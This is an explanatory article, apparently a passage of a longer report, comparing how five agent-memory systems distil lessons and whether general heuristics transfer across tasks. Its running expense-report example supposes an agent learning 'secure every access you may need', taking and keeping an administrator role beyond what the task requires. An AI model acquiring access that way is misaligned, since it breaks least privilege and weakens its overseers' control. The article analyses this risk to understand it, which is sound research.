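# Task-general heuristics in the lessons AI agents distil from experience, and how far they transfer

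## What is a distilled lesson, and what would it mean for one to spread beyond its task?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task step by step. At each step, the model reads an observation, such as a web page or an error message, picks an action, and reads the result. Its parameters are fixed after training, so whatever it works out during a session is lost when the session ends. Many agents therefore have an external memory, a store of text outside the model. Some of that text is advice that a language model wrote after reviewing earlier attempts. A distilled lesson is one piece of such advice, such as "Check that the search returned a result before answering."

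Commercial products now work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code writes notes for itself as it works and reads them in later sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process added that May, which reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and edits the stored memories, with or without a human checking the edits first.

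### One pass through the loop

The agent attempts a task, and the system records its observations, reasoning and actions in order as a trajectory. The system then judges whether the attempt succeeded, using a unit test, a hand-written rule or a second call to a language model that reads the trajectory. In the next step, called distillation, a language model writes one or more lessons based on the trajectory and the verdict, and the system stores them. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "distillation" usually means training a small model to imitate a large one, but here it involves no training.) When a new task arrives, a retrieval step picks some of the stored lessons, usually by how closely their text resembles the task's description, and puts them in the prompt.

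Different systems call their lessons skills, insights or workflows. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (2026) treats all of these as products of one operation, which compresses a set of trajectories {τ₁, …, τ_N} into a memory bank M = {m₁, …, m_K}. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the agent's choice of action at step t as

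a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t)

where I is the standing instruction, o_t the current observation and m_t whatever retrieval returned from memory. The θ stands for the parameters of the backbone model, the language model that drives the agent, and θ never changes. So if an agent with the same instructions handles the same situation differently in March and in June, the difference has to come from m_t, or from chance, since the model samples its actions. This is convenient for anyone who wants to trace a habit to its source: delete the lesson and run the task again.

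Lessons shape how an agent acts, its actions produce new trajectories, and it distils new lessons from those. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this a closed feedback loop, in which an agent's behaviour changes during deployment while the underlying model stays the same.

### From retrying one task to helping on others

The loop grew out of *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which had a narrower purpose. It gave a language-model agent several tries at the same task. One model, the Actor, attempted the task, and an Evaluator scored the attempt. After a failure, a third model, Self-Reflection, read the trajectory and the score and wrote a paragraph on what had gone wrong. The Actor read this paragraph before trying again. The cycle ran until the Evaluator accepted the result or the tries ran out. The agent's memory usually held one to three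 reflections.

One of their test beds was ALFWorld, a set of simulated households that the agent explores through text. Their Evaluator was a crude rule: an attempt counted as stuck if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the reflecting agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of trials, while an agent that started afresh each time stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds.

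In one of these tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on desk 1, where there was also a lamp, but took the mug to desk 2, tried to use a lamp there and failed. In its reflection afterwards, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. Its second try took three actions. The lamp's location is very useful in that room, but only there. Looking for the lamp first might have some use elsewhere, but Reflexion didn't need to separate the two lessons because only the same agent would read them, back in the same room.

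A reflection also depends on whether the agent judged its work correctly. In the programming experiments, the agent judged its programs by tests it had written itself. If a wrong program passed, the agent did not reflect on it, and if a correct program failed, the agent looked for a mistake it had not made. On HumanEval, a collection of Python exercises, about 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another collection, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

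*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended learning from retries of the same task to new tasks. Its agent collected trajectories on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion's retries, and a model then drew up a list of rules for the agent to read on unseen tasks that it could attempt only once. Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe this as a change from "intra-task" improvement to "inter-task" learning, and they explicitly prompted the model for rules that are "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL". The later systems Agent Workflow Memory, AutoManual, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank have the same aim but use different formats. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the field moved from reflection, which corrects the record of a single trajectory, to experience, which abstracts over a cluster of similar trajectories and produces rules far shorter than those trajectories.

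### The folder the agent could not open

Suppose that an agent in a company's back office has to file an expense report for an employee's trip. It opens the form, enters the flights and the hotel, and gets to the field for receipts. The receipts are in a folder that belongs to the finance department, and the system refuses the agent access. It asks for access, nobody answers in time, the form expires, and the attempt counts as a failure. A model that had to distil a lesson from this trajectory could reasonably write any of the following:

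1. "Request the finance-folder role before opening this form."
2. "Before starting any finance form, check which folders it draws on and request access to them."
3. "Before a task with several steps, find out which permissions the later steps need and request them first."
4. "Before any task, secure every access you may need."

Any of the four versions could have prevented the failure, so the trajectory alone gives no reason to prefer one. Saving a draft might have helped too, which has nothing to do with access. Working out which step to blame for a failure is known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment, and Shinn and colleagues name it as a difficulty for useful reflection. Down the list, the wording drops first the particular folder and then the finance department. The last version also drops the applicability condition, the part of a lesson that specifies when it holds. It covers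 "any task" and any access the agent "may need", whereas the version above it covers only access that the later steps do need.

In *Experience Compression Spectrum*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) arrange stored experience on such a scale, from raw traces through episodic memories and procedural skills to declarative rules. Their examples include a dated note that a user wanted a revenue analysis in a table (an episodic memory) and "Always verify computed results against source data before presenting" (a rule). They expect rules to be the most widely reusable of the four, but warn that a rule may be too vague to act on. "Secure every access you may need" has this problem because it doesn't specify which access, from whom, or for how long.

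An agent could fill those gaps in two ways. One is timely authorisation, where it works out what the task requires, asks the person responsible early enough to get an answer, and accepts a refusal. The other is to gather broad access before any task calls for it, for instance by obtaining an administrator role that opens the finance folder and most other things, and to keep that role afterwards.

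The computer security principle of *least privilege* helps tell these apart. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the principle that users, and processes acting for them, should have only the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. Asking ahead of time for the receipts folder meets this standard, but taking the administrator role fails it, even if the agent obtained the role through the proper request form. Both agents act early, but they differ in how much access they seek and in what they do after a refusal or once the report is in. An experiment that only counted early permission requests would miss these differences.

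*Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a reason to expect agents to lean towards the considerate reading unprompted. It describes a restaurant kitchen where every dish needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake might seize all three at the start, but a chef who bakes the cake for the sake of the restaurant has reason to keep them available to the other chefs, whose dishes serve the same end. By this reasoning, an agent that treats the expense report as one small part of the company's work would leave other people's folders alone. But the chef's restraint comes from considering the whole restaurant, and a one-line lesson such as "secure every access you may need", which doesn't mention colleagues, may not convey that wider purpose.

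### A heuristic and a goal

"Secure every access you may need" is an instrumental heuristic, a lesson that recommends gaining or keeping something, such as access, resources, information or time, that is useful for many goals. A goal is what the agent is trying to bring about, in this case a filed expense report. An agent can follow the heuristic without wanting access for its own sake.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related distinction between instrumental goals, which are means to an end, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that instrumental value is a shortcut in computing plans, which a planner should discard wherever it stops working. In his example, a man pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that the chocolate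 is gone.

A stored lesson does not expire automatically in this way. The man knows why the keys were in his pocket, but an agent that reads "secure every access you may need" in its prompt six weeks later has the instruction without the folder, the form or the deadline that prompted it, and must work out whether the reason still applies. The agent could therefore keep following the heuristic after it stops being useful, even without acquiring a new goal. This worry is narrower than the better-known one about instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means serve so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses that thesis.

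### What spreading would take

A lesson spreads if it comes from one kind of task and changes what the agent does on another. Experimenters more often measure cross-task transfer, which is the change in performance on one kind of task caused by lessons from another. Transfer is negative if performance gets worse. A lesson can spread without changing performance. For example, if a lesson led an agent to acquire an administrator role that it never used, a security officer would care about the change in behavior, but the agent's success rate might not change.

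For the lesson from the expense report to spread to, say, booking a venue or repairing a database, five things have to happen:

1. A model writes a lesson about access in the first place.
2. The wording is general enough to cover work outside finance.
3. The lesson reaches the prompt for such work.
4. The agent follows it there.
5. The lesson survives later rounds of editing, so that it is still around when the occasion comes.

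Researchers can test each of these separately. *OPD-Evolver* (2026) divides the loop in much the same way, into writing, selecting, acting on and managing experience. General wording needs its own test here because a lesson about the finance folder can pass all the other tests and help with expense reports for years without affecting any other task.

The chance that one failed attempt leads to a lesson that spreads beyond its task is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If every step had an even chance, the product would be about 3%. But a deployed agent goes through many tasks, and over 100 independent failures the chance of at least one spreading lesson would be about 96%. These numbers are invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent, since the same backbone model may write and read all the lessons. Even so, one unlikely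 step probably gives little protection unless it is very unlikely.

How easily a lesson reaches other tasks depends largely on engineering choices. Zhao and colleagues' ExpeL agent has its full list of insights in the prompt for every evaluation task, so a lesson can reach a task that does not resemble the one it came from. Claude Code keeps separate notes for each project, so by default a note from one project would not reach another, however general its wording. Even within a project, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, when a session starts.

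A lesson that reaches the prompt may still not influence the agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering the memories of four systems, across 13 backbone models and 9 environments. When they removed the raw trajectories that some systems show the agent as examples, performance dropped substantially on most tasks. When they corrupted the distilled lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, performance mostly stayed the same. In ReasoningBank, which gives the agent lessons but no raw trajectories, deleting the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless filler made almost no difference. Some of the benefit apparently comes from having a block of text in that position, whatever its content. These results are a serious reason to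 doubt that agents follow their lessons closely, and a gain in success rate is not enough to show that they do. But the results do not show that agents ignore their lessons, because the study measured only task success, which would not reveal an effect that left the outcome unchanged, such as an unused administrator role.

A system that never edits its memory would keep the lesson "check which folders the form draws on" indefinitely, but its performance may suffer. *Hippo* (2026) reports that agents can lose their early gains and end up performing worse than an agent with no memory if they keep accumulating experience without consolidating it, that is, repeatedly merging and rewriting what they have stored. Developers therefore have good reason to consolidate, but each consolidation may broaden the lesson or remove it.

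## How do the five systems turn past attempts into lessons?

All five systems run the same loop: an agent attempts a task, the attempt is judged, a model distils lessons from it, and the system retrieves lessons for later tasks. The systems differ in which attempts they learn from, what they tell the distilling model to write, how they edit what it writes and how much of this text the agent sees on the next task. These choices determine whether the model writes a lesson like "request the finance-folder role before opening this form", and how broadly it words the lesson.

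The systems date from 2023 to 2025 and ran on models from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would probably write better lessons from the same material, but the procedures for storing and reading the lessons don't depend on the model.

### ExpeL: a list of rules under constant vote

Zhao and colleagues separate practice from distillation. Their agent, which runs on GPT-3.5, first practises on the training tasks, with up to three Reflexion-style retries on each. All its trajectories, both failed and successful, go into a pool. Once practice is over, a second model, GPT-4, reads the pool and writes the rules.

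GPT-4 makes two passes. In the first, it compares a failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same task to find what made the difference. In the second, it reads batches of successful attempts at different tasks to find good habits they share. Each batch holds eight attempts for ALFWorld, eight for HotpotQA (questions the agent answers by searching Wikipedia), and four for WebShop (a simulated online store).

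This process uses a failure only when the agent has also succeeded at the same task, so tasks it never solves yield no lessons, even if the failures were instructive. The process also leaves out the agent's own reflections. When Zhao and colleagues added them to GPT-4's input, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, about the same as the 28% scored by a plain agent without lessons. They suspect that some of the reflections described things that had not happened.

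At each step, GPT-4 sees the current list of rules, which starts out empty, and can change it with four kinds of operation. ADD puts in a new rule, which should be very different from the existing ones and relevant to other tasks. EDIT rewrites a rule that is "not general enough" or that GPT-4 can improve in another way. UPVOTE supports a rule that is strongly relevant to the current task, and DOWNVOTE opposes one that contradicts or duplicates another. GPT-4 may use at most four operations per step, and only one on any existing rule. Zhao and colleagues ask for rules that are "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" and forbid GPT-4 to mention the trials it has just read, because every rule should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE".

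Each rule carries an importance count c. If a rule has since received u upvotes, e edits and d downvotes, then

c = 2 + u + e − d

and the system deletes the rule when c reaches zero. A new rule that nobody supports is gone after two downvotes. Zhao and colleagues introduced the count because even a successful attempt can be clumsy and suggest a bad rule.

The vote is a weak test of quality, though, because GPT-4 votes while reading trajectories that the agent recorded before the rule existed. A rule can therefore gain support without any agent having tried it. The count also slightly favours broad wording, because GPT-4 may edit a rule that is too narrow, and the edit makes that rule harder to remove.

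At test time, the agent's prompt contains the whole list of rules and the successful training trajectories from the tasks most similar to the new one (up to six for HotpotQA, up to two for the others). The finished lists that Zhao and colleagues print have 13 to 20 rules, which fit easily in the prompt. For longer lists, they suggest retrieving only some of the rules, which would mean the agent no longer sees every rule on every task.

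For a new kind of task, Zhao and colleagues add a step in which GPT-4 plays a teacher who learned the rules on the old task. It reads a few worked examples of the new task and condenses the rules into a short paragraph of instructions for a student agent. The student must treat this paragraph as "MANDATORY", whereas the ordinary agent may use its list as a reference. Any transfer they measure this way depends on how GPT-4 adapts the rules as well as on the rules themselves.

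### AutoManual: rules that begin with their scope

*AutoManual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which promotes a rival system, dismisses ExpeL's rules as "armchair general" because a model distils them only after practice has ended, so the agent has no chance to find out whether they work. The paper also found importance scores unreliable, because the model that assigned them was overconfident about all its rules.

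AutoManual practises one task at a time and distils lessons after each. On ALFWorld, it practised on up to 36 household tasks, six of each of six kinds, and stopped practising a kind after three successes in a row. It used GPT-4-turbo for every role.

The first role is the Planner, which does the task by writing short Python programs. Before each program, it lists by number the rules it intends to apply. At the end, it writes a conclusion. If the attempt succeeded, this is a tidied version of the code that worked, with a note on any mistakes along the way, and if it failed, an account of what probably went wrong.

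The Builder then reads the whole trajectory, including the Planner's reasoning, and updates the rules. If there were errors, it must first decide whether the rules failed to cover the situation or the Planner failed to follow them. Its next instructions depend on the answer:

- If the Planner solved the task after a mistake that the rules did not cover, the Builder records both the working method and the correction.
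- If the Planner ignored a good rule, the Builder emphasises that rule or adds a warning to it.
- If the task failed in a way the rules did not cover, the Builder records the situation, the action and the result. It may not present any part of the attempt as a successful method, and it should not rush to name a cause.

The last of these instructions is unusually cautious. An agent that could not open the finance folder would record that fact, but would wait for more evidence before theorizing about what to do.

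There are six types of rule. A "special phenomenon" is something surprising that the agent observed, and a "special mechanism" is a fact about how the environment works. A "useful helper method" is a piece of reusable code, and a "success process" lists the steps for completing a kind of task. The remaining two are the "corrected error" and the "unsolved error". Besides its type and its text, every rule has an example, often in code, and a log of the episodes and earlier rules it came from.

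AutoManual's instructions for wording rules are nearly the opposite of ExpeL's. New rules must be "targeted and precise", and each must open with the situations in which it holds, whereas ExpeL leaves it to GPT-4 whether a rule has an applicability condition. AutoManual's rules can still become more general later, since its Builder may combine small rules into larger ones or derive deeper rules from them.

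When the list grows beyond 12 rules, a third role, the Consolidator, merges and deletes rules. It can look up the trajectories behind a rule before deciding. It may not merge two success processes or two helper methods. When it merges other rules, it should preserve their details, preferably by inserting the content of one into the other. After practice, a Formulator groups the surviving rules by situation, introduces each group with its key points and overall principles, and arranges everything into a manual that runs from basic to complex.

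On a test task, the Planner reads the full manual, without the logs. It also gets the stored code from the most similar earlier task or, if none exists for that kind of task, a reflection on a past failure. Chen and colleagues admit that putting every rule in the prompt may not work in larger environments, and that the Planner sometimes does not follow the rules.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one by one to see which mattered. With GPT-4-turbo, the full version completed 97.4% of ALFWorld's test tasks. This fell to 90.7% when the Builder worked from a finished collection of trajectories, as in ExpeL. It was 91.5% without the rule types, 92.7% without the examples and 96.5% without the Formulator. Alternating practice with rule-writing and adding detail to the rules therefore contributed more than the manual's layout did. However, the researchers gave the agent a worked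 example and several initial rules that they had derived from it by hand, including a search routine that survives in the finished manual.

### Agent Workflow Memory: recipes with blanks

The lessons in ExpeL are mostly advice, whereas *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines called workflows. A workflow starts with a description of what it achieves, followed by a series of steps. Each step gives the state of the web page, the reasoning behind the next move, and the move itself as a command, such as a click on a particular button.

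A language model writes the workflows after reading one or more tasks and the actions that completed them. Wang and colleagues prompt it to find sequences of actions that recur across tasks and to write them as reusable, non-overlapping sub-routines of at least two steps each. It must also replace whatever varies between tasks with a named variable. For example, a purchase of dry cat food yields a routine for searching a shop, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food.

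This is a request for a limited kind of generality. The routine works for any product, and because it covers only the search, it can be part of many larger tasks. But it may still depend on that shop's buttons and the order of its pages. Replacing a value with a variable is also a much smaller step than asking what principle made the purchase succeed.

Wang and colleagues run the system in two ways. Offline, it learns from existing examples. Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from many real websites, includes a training set with correct actions. The system puts all the training examples from one website into a single prompt, extracts the workflows and does not change them afterwards.

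In the online setting, Agent Workflow Memory learns only from the test tasks, as it attempts them. Wang and colleagues used this method on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five working imitations of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the system extracts workflows from the attempt and adds them to its memory before the next task. It learns nothing from attempts judged to have failed. The agent with the expired expense form would therefore leave no lesson, which makes Agent Workflow Memory the least likely of the five systems to turn a blocked permission into a general precaution. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attempt wrongly judged successful produces a workflow that can mislead the agent later.

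The online procedure adds workflows to the memory but never revises or deletes them. New workflows can build on earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned a routine for finding a place by name. When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent followed that routine and took some further steps, which produced a longer workflow containing the first.

Each website has its own memory. An agent working on the forum sees none of the shop's workflows but all of the forum's, since a site has only about seven on average. Wang and colleagues found that 94% of WebArena's test tasks used these workflows. To test the offline workflows on unfamiliar Mind2Web sites, they instead gave the agent a random selection from other sites in the same domain or, when the domain was also new, from any domain. Random selection is crude, but it is useful for studying transfer because a similarity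 search cannot have picked out the few workflows that happened to fit.

They also built two variants, one of which uses a simple program instead of a language model for the extraction. The program keeps one successful attempt for each distinct sequence of actions, removes the commands that could not have run, and stores the rest unchanged, including task-specific details such as the cat food. Comparing this variant with the original helps show what abstraction adds.

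The other variant turns each workflow into a command that runs the entire routine in one call. Agents called these commands in only 18.5% of tasks. The commands also could not adapt to changes on the page. On a flight-booking site, for example, typing "New York" brings up a menu of nearby airports, and a routine that runs from start to finish without looking at the page cannot choose from it. An agent that reads the same workflow as text can look at the menu before taking the next step.

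### Dynamic Cheatsheet: one page, rewritten every time

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly exam questions and puzzles, such as competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each attempt is a written solution, sometimes with Python code that the model can run. The system has no separate training stage. The model answers the questions one after another and keeps a single sheet of notes as it goes.

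One language model plays two roles, as a generator that answers questions and a curator that maintains the sheet. In the cumulative variant, let x_i be the i-th question and M_i the sheet at that point. The generator answers first, and the curator rewrites the sheet afterwards:

ỹ_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

M_{i+1} = Cur(M_i, x_i, ỹ_i)

The curator has no access to the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution ỹ_i was right and whether it contains anything worth keeping. Suzgun and colleagues have it weigh the "usefulness and generalizability" of the new solution, correct or remove entries that have proved wrong or that a better method has replaced, and keep the sheet short and clear. They use the same instructions for every kind of question.

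The second variant adds retrieval and reverses the order. When a question arrives, the system first looks up the three most similar earlier questions, together with the answers the model gave to them. Call these R_i. The curator rewrites the sheet with this material and the new question in view, and the generator then answers from the new sheet:

M_i = Cur(M_{i−1}, x_i, R_i)

ỹ_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

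The change in order affects which attempts lead to lessons. In the cumulative variant, the curator reviews every attempt as soon as it ends, whereas in the retrieval variant, an answer influences the sheet only if a later question is similar enough for it to be retrieved. The retrieval variant's curator also receives the next question before writing, so it could tailor its notes to that question. Suzgun and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it often improves accuracy, but it may make the notes less general.

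In ExpeL, GPT-4 edits the list one rule at a time, and the rules it doesn't edit stay exactly as they were. The curator of a cheatsheet has to write out the whole sheet at every revision, so any entry it leaves out is lost. Suzgun and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote that the previous content was preserved without actually copying it, so the content was lost.

Even a small risk of losing an entry at each revision adds up. If, for illustration, an entry had a 99% chance of surviving each revision, independently of the others, its chance of surviving 100 revisions would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A curator probably takes more care over entries it has just used, so a precaution that is rarely relevant, such as one about permissions, would be among the most likely to be lost.

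The quality of the notes also depends on the model that keeps them. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, solved too few hard problems to fill the sheet with sound methods. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, it did worse with either variant than with no sheet. Suzgun and colleagues add that a mistaken method on the sheet can spread to all similar questions. The notes also increase token use. On the same AIME questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an average of 370 tokens without them, 1,035 with the retrieval variant and 1,831 with the cumulative one.

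In every variant, the generator receives the entire current sheet. Retrieval selects only old answers, for the curator to read. A note about geometry is therefore still there when the next question is about probability, as long as the curator has kept it. The experiments limit how far notes can transfer, though, because Suzgun and colleagues assume that all the questions in a sequence come from the same distribution, and they report results one benchmark at a time.

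### ReasoningBank: strategies from successes and failures

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReasoningBank* that systems that store trajectories or workflows keep too much detail about what the agent did and learn too little from failures. ReasoningBank was designed to store strategies drawn from both successes and failures. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on WebArena, Mind2Web and SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems that the agent has to fix in existing code.

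The bank starts empty, and tasks arrive one by one. After each task, a language model reads the request and the trajectory and, without seeing the right answer, labels the attempt a success or a failure. From a success, the system extracts strategies that seem to have worked, and from a failure, it extracts pitfalls and ideas about what the agent should have done instead. One trajectory usually yields several lessons. For web tasks, the system works from the agent's recorded thinking and actions, because the full pages would be too long.

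Each lesson in ReasoningBank, called a memory item, has a title that names the strategy, a one-sentence description, and a main text that gives reasoning steps, grounds for decisions or practical observations. Ouyang and colleagues designed the items to leave out low-level execution details and keep reasoning patterns that could be useful elsewhere. ExpeL asks for similar lessons, but it writes a shared list of rules from many attempts, while ReasoningBank usually writes its items from a single attempt, so the model has less evidence for deciding which features of that attempt were accidental.

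The labels are often wrong. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 72.7% of attempts correctly, so more than a quarter went through the wrong kind of extraction. When a failed attempt is labelled a success, the system turns it into a recommendation to repeat the same approach.

To see how much the judge's accuracy matters, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with the true labels and flipped a fixed share of them at random. The agent's success rate hardly changed as label accuracy varied between 70% and 90%, though perfect labels gave the best result. In *ReasoningBank*, their own account of the work for Google Research, Yan and Lee (2026) conclude that the judge does not need to be perfectly accurate.

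That holds for random errors, but a real judge is more likely to repeat the same mistake, for instance by accepting any attempt that ends with a confident answer. The results may also be stable because the content of the lessons has little effect on performance. The tests with altered memories found that agents with ReasoningBank do almost as well with meaningless filler as with real lessons, in which case wrong labels would do little harm.

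Another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues suggests that the content of the lessons does matter. On the same shopping tasks, their agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from apparent successes only, and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failures. When they gave failures to Agent Workflow Memory, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A routine copied from a failed attempt repeats the failure, so a system needs a way to turn failures into warnings. The differences are only a few percentage points on one group of tasks, which is not enough to overturn the evidence from filler text.

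The system adds new items to the bank but never merges, corrects or deletes any, so duplicates can pile up and bad items stay. Yan and Lee leave better consolidation to future work. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues describe a strategy that matured over time, from following links to checking its own results and then to comparing them with the task's requirements. Presumably the early version stayed in the bank and guided the agent's attempts at later tasks, which led to more sophisticated items.

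Because the system doesn't edit the bank to keep it small, it has to select which items to use when a task arrives. It converts the request into an embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, and looks for the past experiences closest to it. It then adds the items from those experiences to the agent's standing instructions, and the agent doesn't see the rest of the bank.

Under this arrangement, the agent retrieves a lesson together with the experience that produced it. Suppose the failed expense report had led to a lesson about checking permissions before any task with several steps. Its wording would also fit a database repair. But if the search ranks experiences by how closely the original request resembles the new one, the expense report is unlikely to come up for a database repair, so the agent would probably never read the lesson.

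Ouyang and colleagues also describe an extension that gives the distilling model more to compare. In its parallel form, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the model extracts lessons by contrasting the attempts, much as GPT-4 does with ExpeL's pairs. In the sequential form, the agent keeps revising a single attempt, and the model can learn from its intermediate notes. With five parallel attempts, the success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. This figure is based on one randomly chosen attempt per task, not the best of the five.

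### Who asks for general lessons, and who reads them

These design choices affect two of the conditions for a lesson to spread: whether it is worded generally and whether it appears in the prompt. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet favour general lessons and include them in the prompt for every task in the sequence, so they restrict the spread of lessons least. ReasoningBank also prompts for general lessons, but then filters them by similarity. AutoManual shows the agent all its rules, but prompts for rules that include their own limits.

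| System | Do the designers ask for general lessons? | Does every later task get every lesson? |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Yes, "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" rules | Yes, the full list |
| AutoManual | No, "targeted and precise" rules with a stated scope, though the system may broaden them later | Yes, the full manual, built from at most 12 rules |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Partly: recurring routines, with variables in place of specific values | Normally only on the same website |
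| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes, the curator weighs how well a solution generalises | Yes, everything still on the sheet |
| ReasoningBank | Yes, strategies without low-level details | No, only items from the most similar past experiences |

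## How abstract are the lessons they store?

Asking a model for general lessons does not guarantee that it will write them. One way to check is to sort the lessons that the five systems stored by how far each would carry:

- A fact about one task holds only there. In the Reflexion example, the lamp was on desk 1 of one particular room.
- A fact about one environment holds for every task in it. An ALFWorld agent, for instance, can carry only one object at a time.
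- A procedure for one domain applies to one kind of work in many environments. Putting the price limit in the search query is useful in most online shops.
- A task-general heuristic applies to many kinds of work, such as trying something else when an action has failed.

A lesson's level of abstraction depends on what would have to change before it stopped being useful: the task, the environment, the kind of work, or almost nothing. "Request the finance-folder role before opening this form" is a fact about one environment, because it holds for every trip that an employee files through that form. Checking which folders any finance form uses is a procedure for one domain. "Find out which permissions the later steps need" and "secure every access you may need" are both task-general heuristics, even though only the first has a sensible limit, because the scale measures only how widely a lesson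 applies.

It also ignores the form of a lesson. Zhang and colleagues' spectrum runs from raw traces to declarative rules, but a declarative rule can still be narrow, such as one that applies only to a single microwave.

### Examples from the five systems

The lessons below come from the papers on the five systems, and most are paraphrased. The researchers may have chosen some of them because they look impressive, and several lessons fall between two levels. The table therefore illustrates the range but cannot show how common each level is.

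| System | Stored lesson | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Put the price range in the search query when shopping | Procedure for one domain |
| ExpeL | When searching for an item, consider its "nature" and its "typical usage" | Procedure for one domain |
| ExpeL | If an attempt fails, reassess and consider alternatives before repeating it | Task-general heuristic |
| AutoManual | The microwave will heat a mug even with an egg already inside | Fact about one environment |
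| AutoManual | To heat or cool an object: find it, take it, heat or cool it, carry it to its destination, put it down | Procedure for one domain |
| AutoManual | Code should confirm real changes, such as the agent's location, and not look for a set phrase in the output | Procedure for one domain |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Steps for searching a shop for "{product-name}" | Between a fact about one environment and a procedure for one domain |
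| Agent Workflow Memory | Steps for finding a place on a map site and then its zip code | Between a fact about one environment and a procedure for one domain |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | A Python program that solves the Game of 24 by brute force | Procedure for one domain |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Algebraic techniques kept from earlier competition questions | Procedure for one domain |
| ReasoningBank | Look through the full order history, not only the recent orders | Procedure for one domain |
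| ReasoningBank | Use a shop's filters to reach a product category | Procedure for one domain |
| ReasoningBank | Compare the result with what the task required | Task-general heuristic |

Most of these are procedures for one domain. The complete rule lists that Zhao and colleagues print for ExpeL are similar, and they are better evidence than single quotations. Of the 15 rules for WebShop, 14 mention products, prices or purchases, and the other is advice on choosing search terms. The designers had asked for general rules, but GPT-4 saw only shopping trajectories, so its rules only needed to be general enough to cover all kinds of shopping. One rule in the HotpotQA list starts with advice to break any "complex task" into smaller parts, then gives better search queries as a reason. None of the printed rules is about permissions or credentials.

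No lesson in the table is just a fact about one task, but some broader lessons contain such facts. One rule in the manual that Chen and colleagues print is that the agent should include every possible location in its search, because objects can be in unconventional places. The rule's example is a bar of soap that the agent found on a toilet. An agent in another house could apply the general rule and ignore the example, or it could start its next search for soap at the toilet.

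ExpeL's advice about an item's "nature" and "typical usage" has the same structure, and continues with the example that a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this rule changed how the agent searched. When the task was to cool a pan, an agent without lessons searched countertops, cabinets and drawers and failed. The ExpeL agent started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one.

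This is weaker evidence for the general advice than it may seem, because the rule's example links pans to stove burners. The agent could have succeeded by copying the example without thinking about typical usage. Its prompt also included successful trajectories from similar tasks, which may have shown it where pans were. A search for an object that neither the rule nor the trajectories mentioned would have been a better test.

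### A lesson that became more general

The clearest published case of a lesson moving up the scale is the ReasoningBank strategy that matured over time. Ouyang and colleagues call this strategy, which is about finding a particular user's information on a website, "User-Specific Information Navigation", and describe four stages:

1. The agent looks for the right navigation links and follows them.
2. It checks identifiers again to avoid simple mistakes.
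3. It uses whatever search or filter functions the site has, to make sure that nothing is missing before it gives a result.
4. It cross-references what it has found with the requirements of the task, and reconsiders its options.

The first stage is a procedure for using websites, while the last would apply to almost any work, including an expense report, even though its title still refers to user information. If this pattern is common, general lessons can develop from specific ones. An agent might start with a note about one finance folder and, over many tasks, develop it into general advice about permissions.

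Ouyang and colleagues present this as a case study, though, and do not report how many strategies developed in the same way or how many became narrower. They also describe the strategy as one item that evolves, but ReasoningBank only adds items, so the four stages must be separate items on the same theme.

That makes selection a concern. The system can extract up to three items from each trajectory, so the 182 tasks on WebArena's administration site alone could produce 546. The model also writes them at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the wording. Among hundreds of such items, a reader could probably find four that seem to form a progression, even without an overall trend. To establish a trend, someone would have to score every item for abstraction and compare early items with late ones.

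### Two ways to measure abstraction

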